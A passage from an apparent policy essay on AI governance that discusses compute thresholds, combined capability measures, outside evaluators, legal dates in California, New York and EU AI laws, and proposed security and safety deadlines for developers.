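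Many earlier proposals relied on computing power as a measure, but it has become less useful. Epoch AI warned that companies could use reinforcement learning to build models far more capable than a computing threshold was meant to catch. Kaplan has disclosed that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10²⁶ operations, the figure that California's AI safety law uses to define a frontier model. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, calls this really bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing centres. A reply to the post points out that Anthropic's strongest models may still have used more than 10²⁶ operations.

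Kaplan wants to combine several measures, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. A combination is harder to game than a single measure, but it gives companies more room to argue about whether anyone has crossed the threshold. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. That would help only if the evaluators are allowed to publish what they find.

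### Dates for AI safety work

No AI law or prominent proposal appears to set a date by which developers must have made transformative AI safe. GovAI reports that California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act all drew on company safety frameworks. The dates in these laws determine when duties begin. From 1 January 2027, for example, New York's law will require large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026. Pachocki's limits would last until researchers reached a milestone, however long that took.

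Companies have set some deadlines for themselves. In February 2026 Anthropic gave itself until 1 January 2027 to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks at least as well as everyone in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it finished on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run from April to September. Anthropic chose the goal and graded the result, so this is weak evidence that deadlines speed up safety work. But it does show that a company can set a deadline for safety research when it can define in advance what counts as finished.

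Governments could do the same for preparations that don't depend on knowing when transformative AI will arrive. Anthropic's policy suggests that, at its higher thresholds, the industry would probably need roughly the level of security that the research organisation RAND calls SL4, at which even well-funded attackers could not easily steal a model. A law could require every large developer to reach that level by the end of 2028 and have outside inspectors check it. If a law required developers to prove by the same date that a superhuman model shares its makers' goals, they would probably produce only a report, because nobody yet has a test for this.
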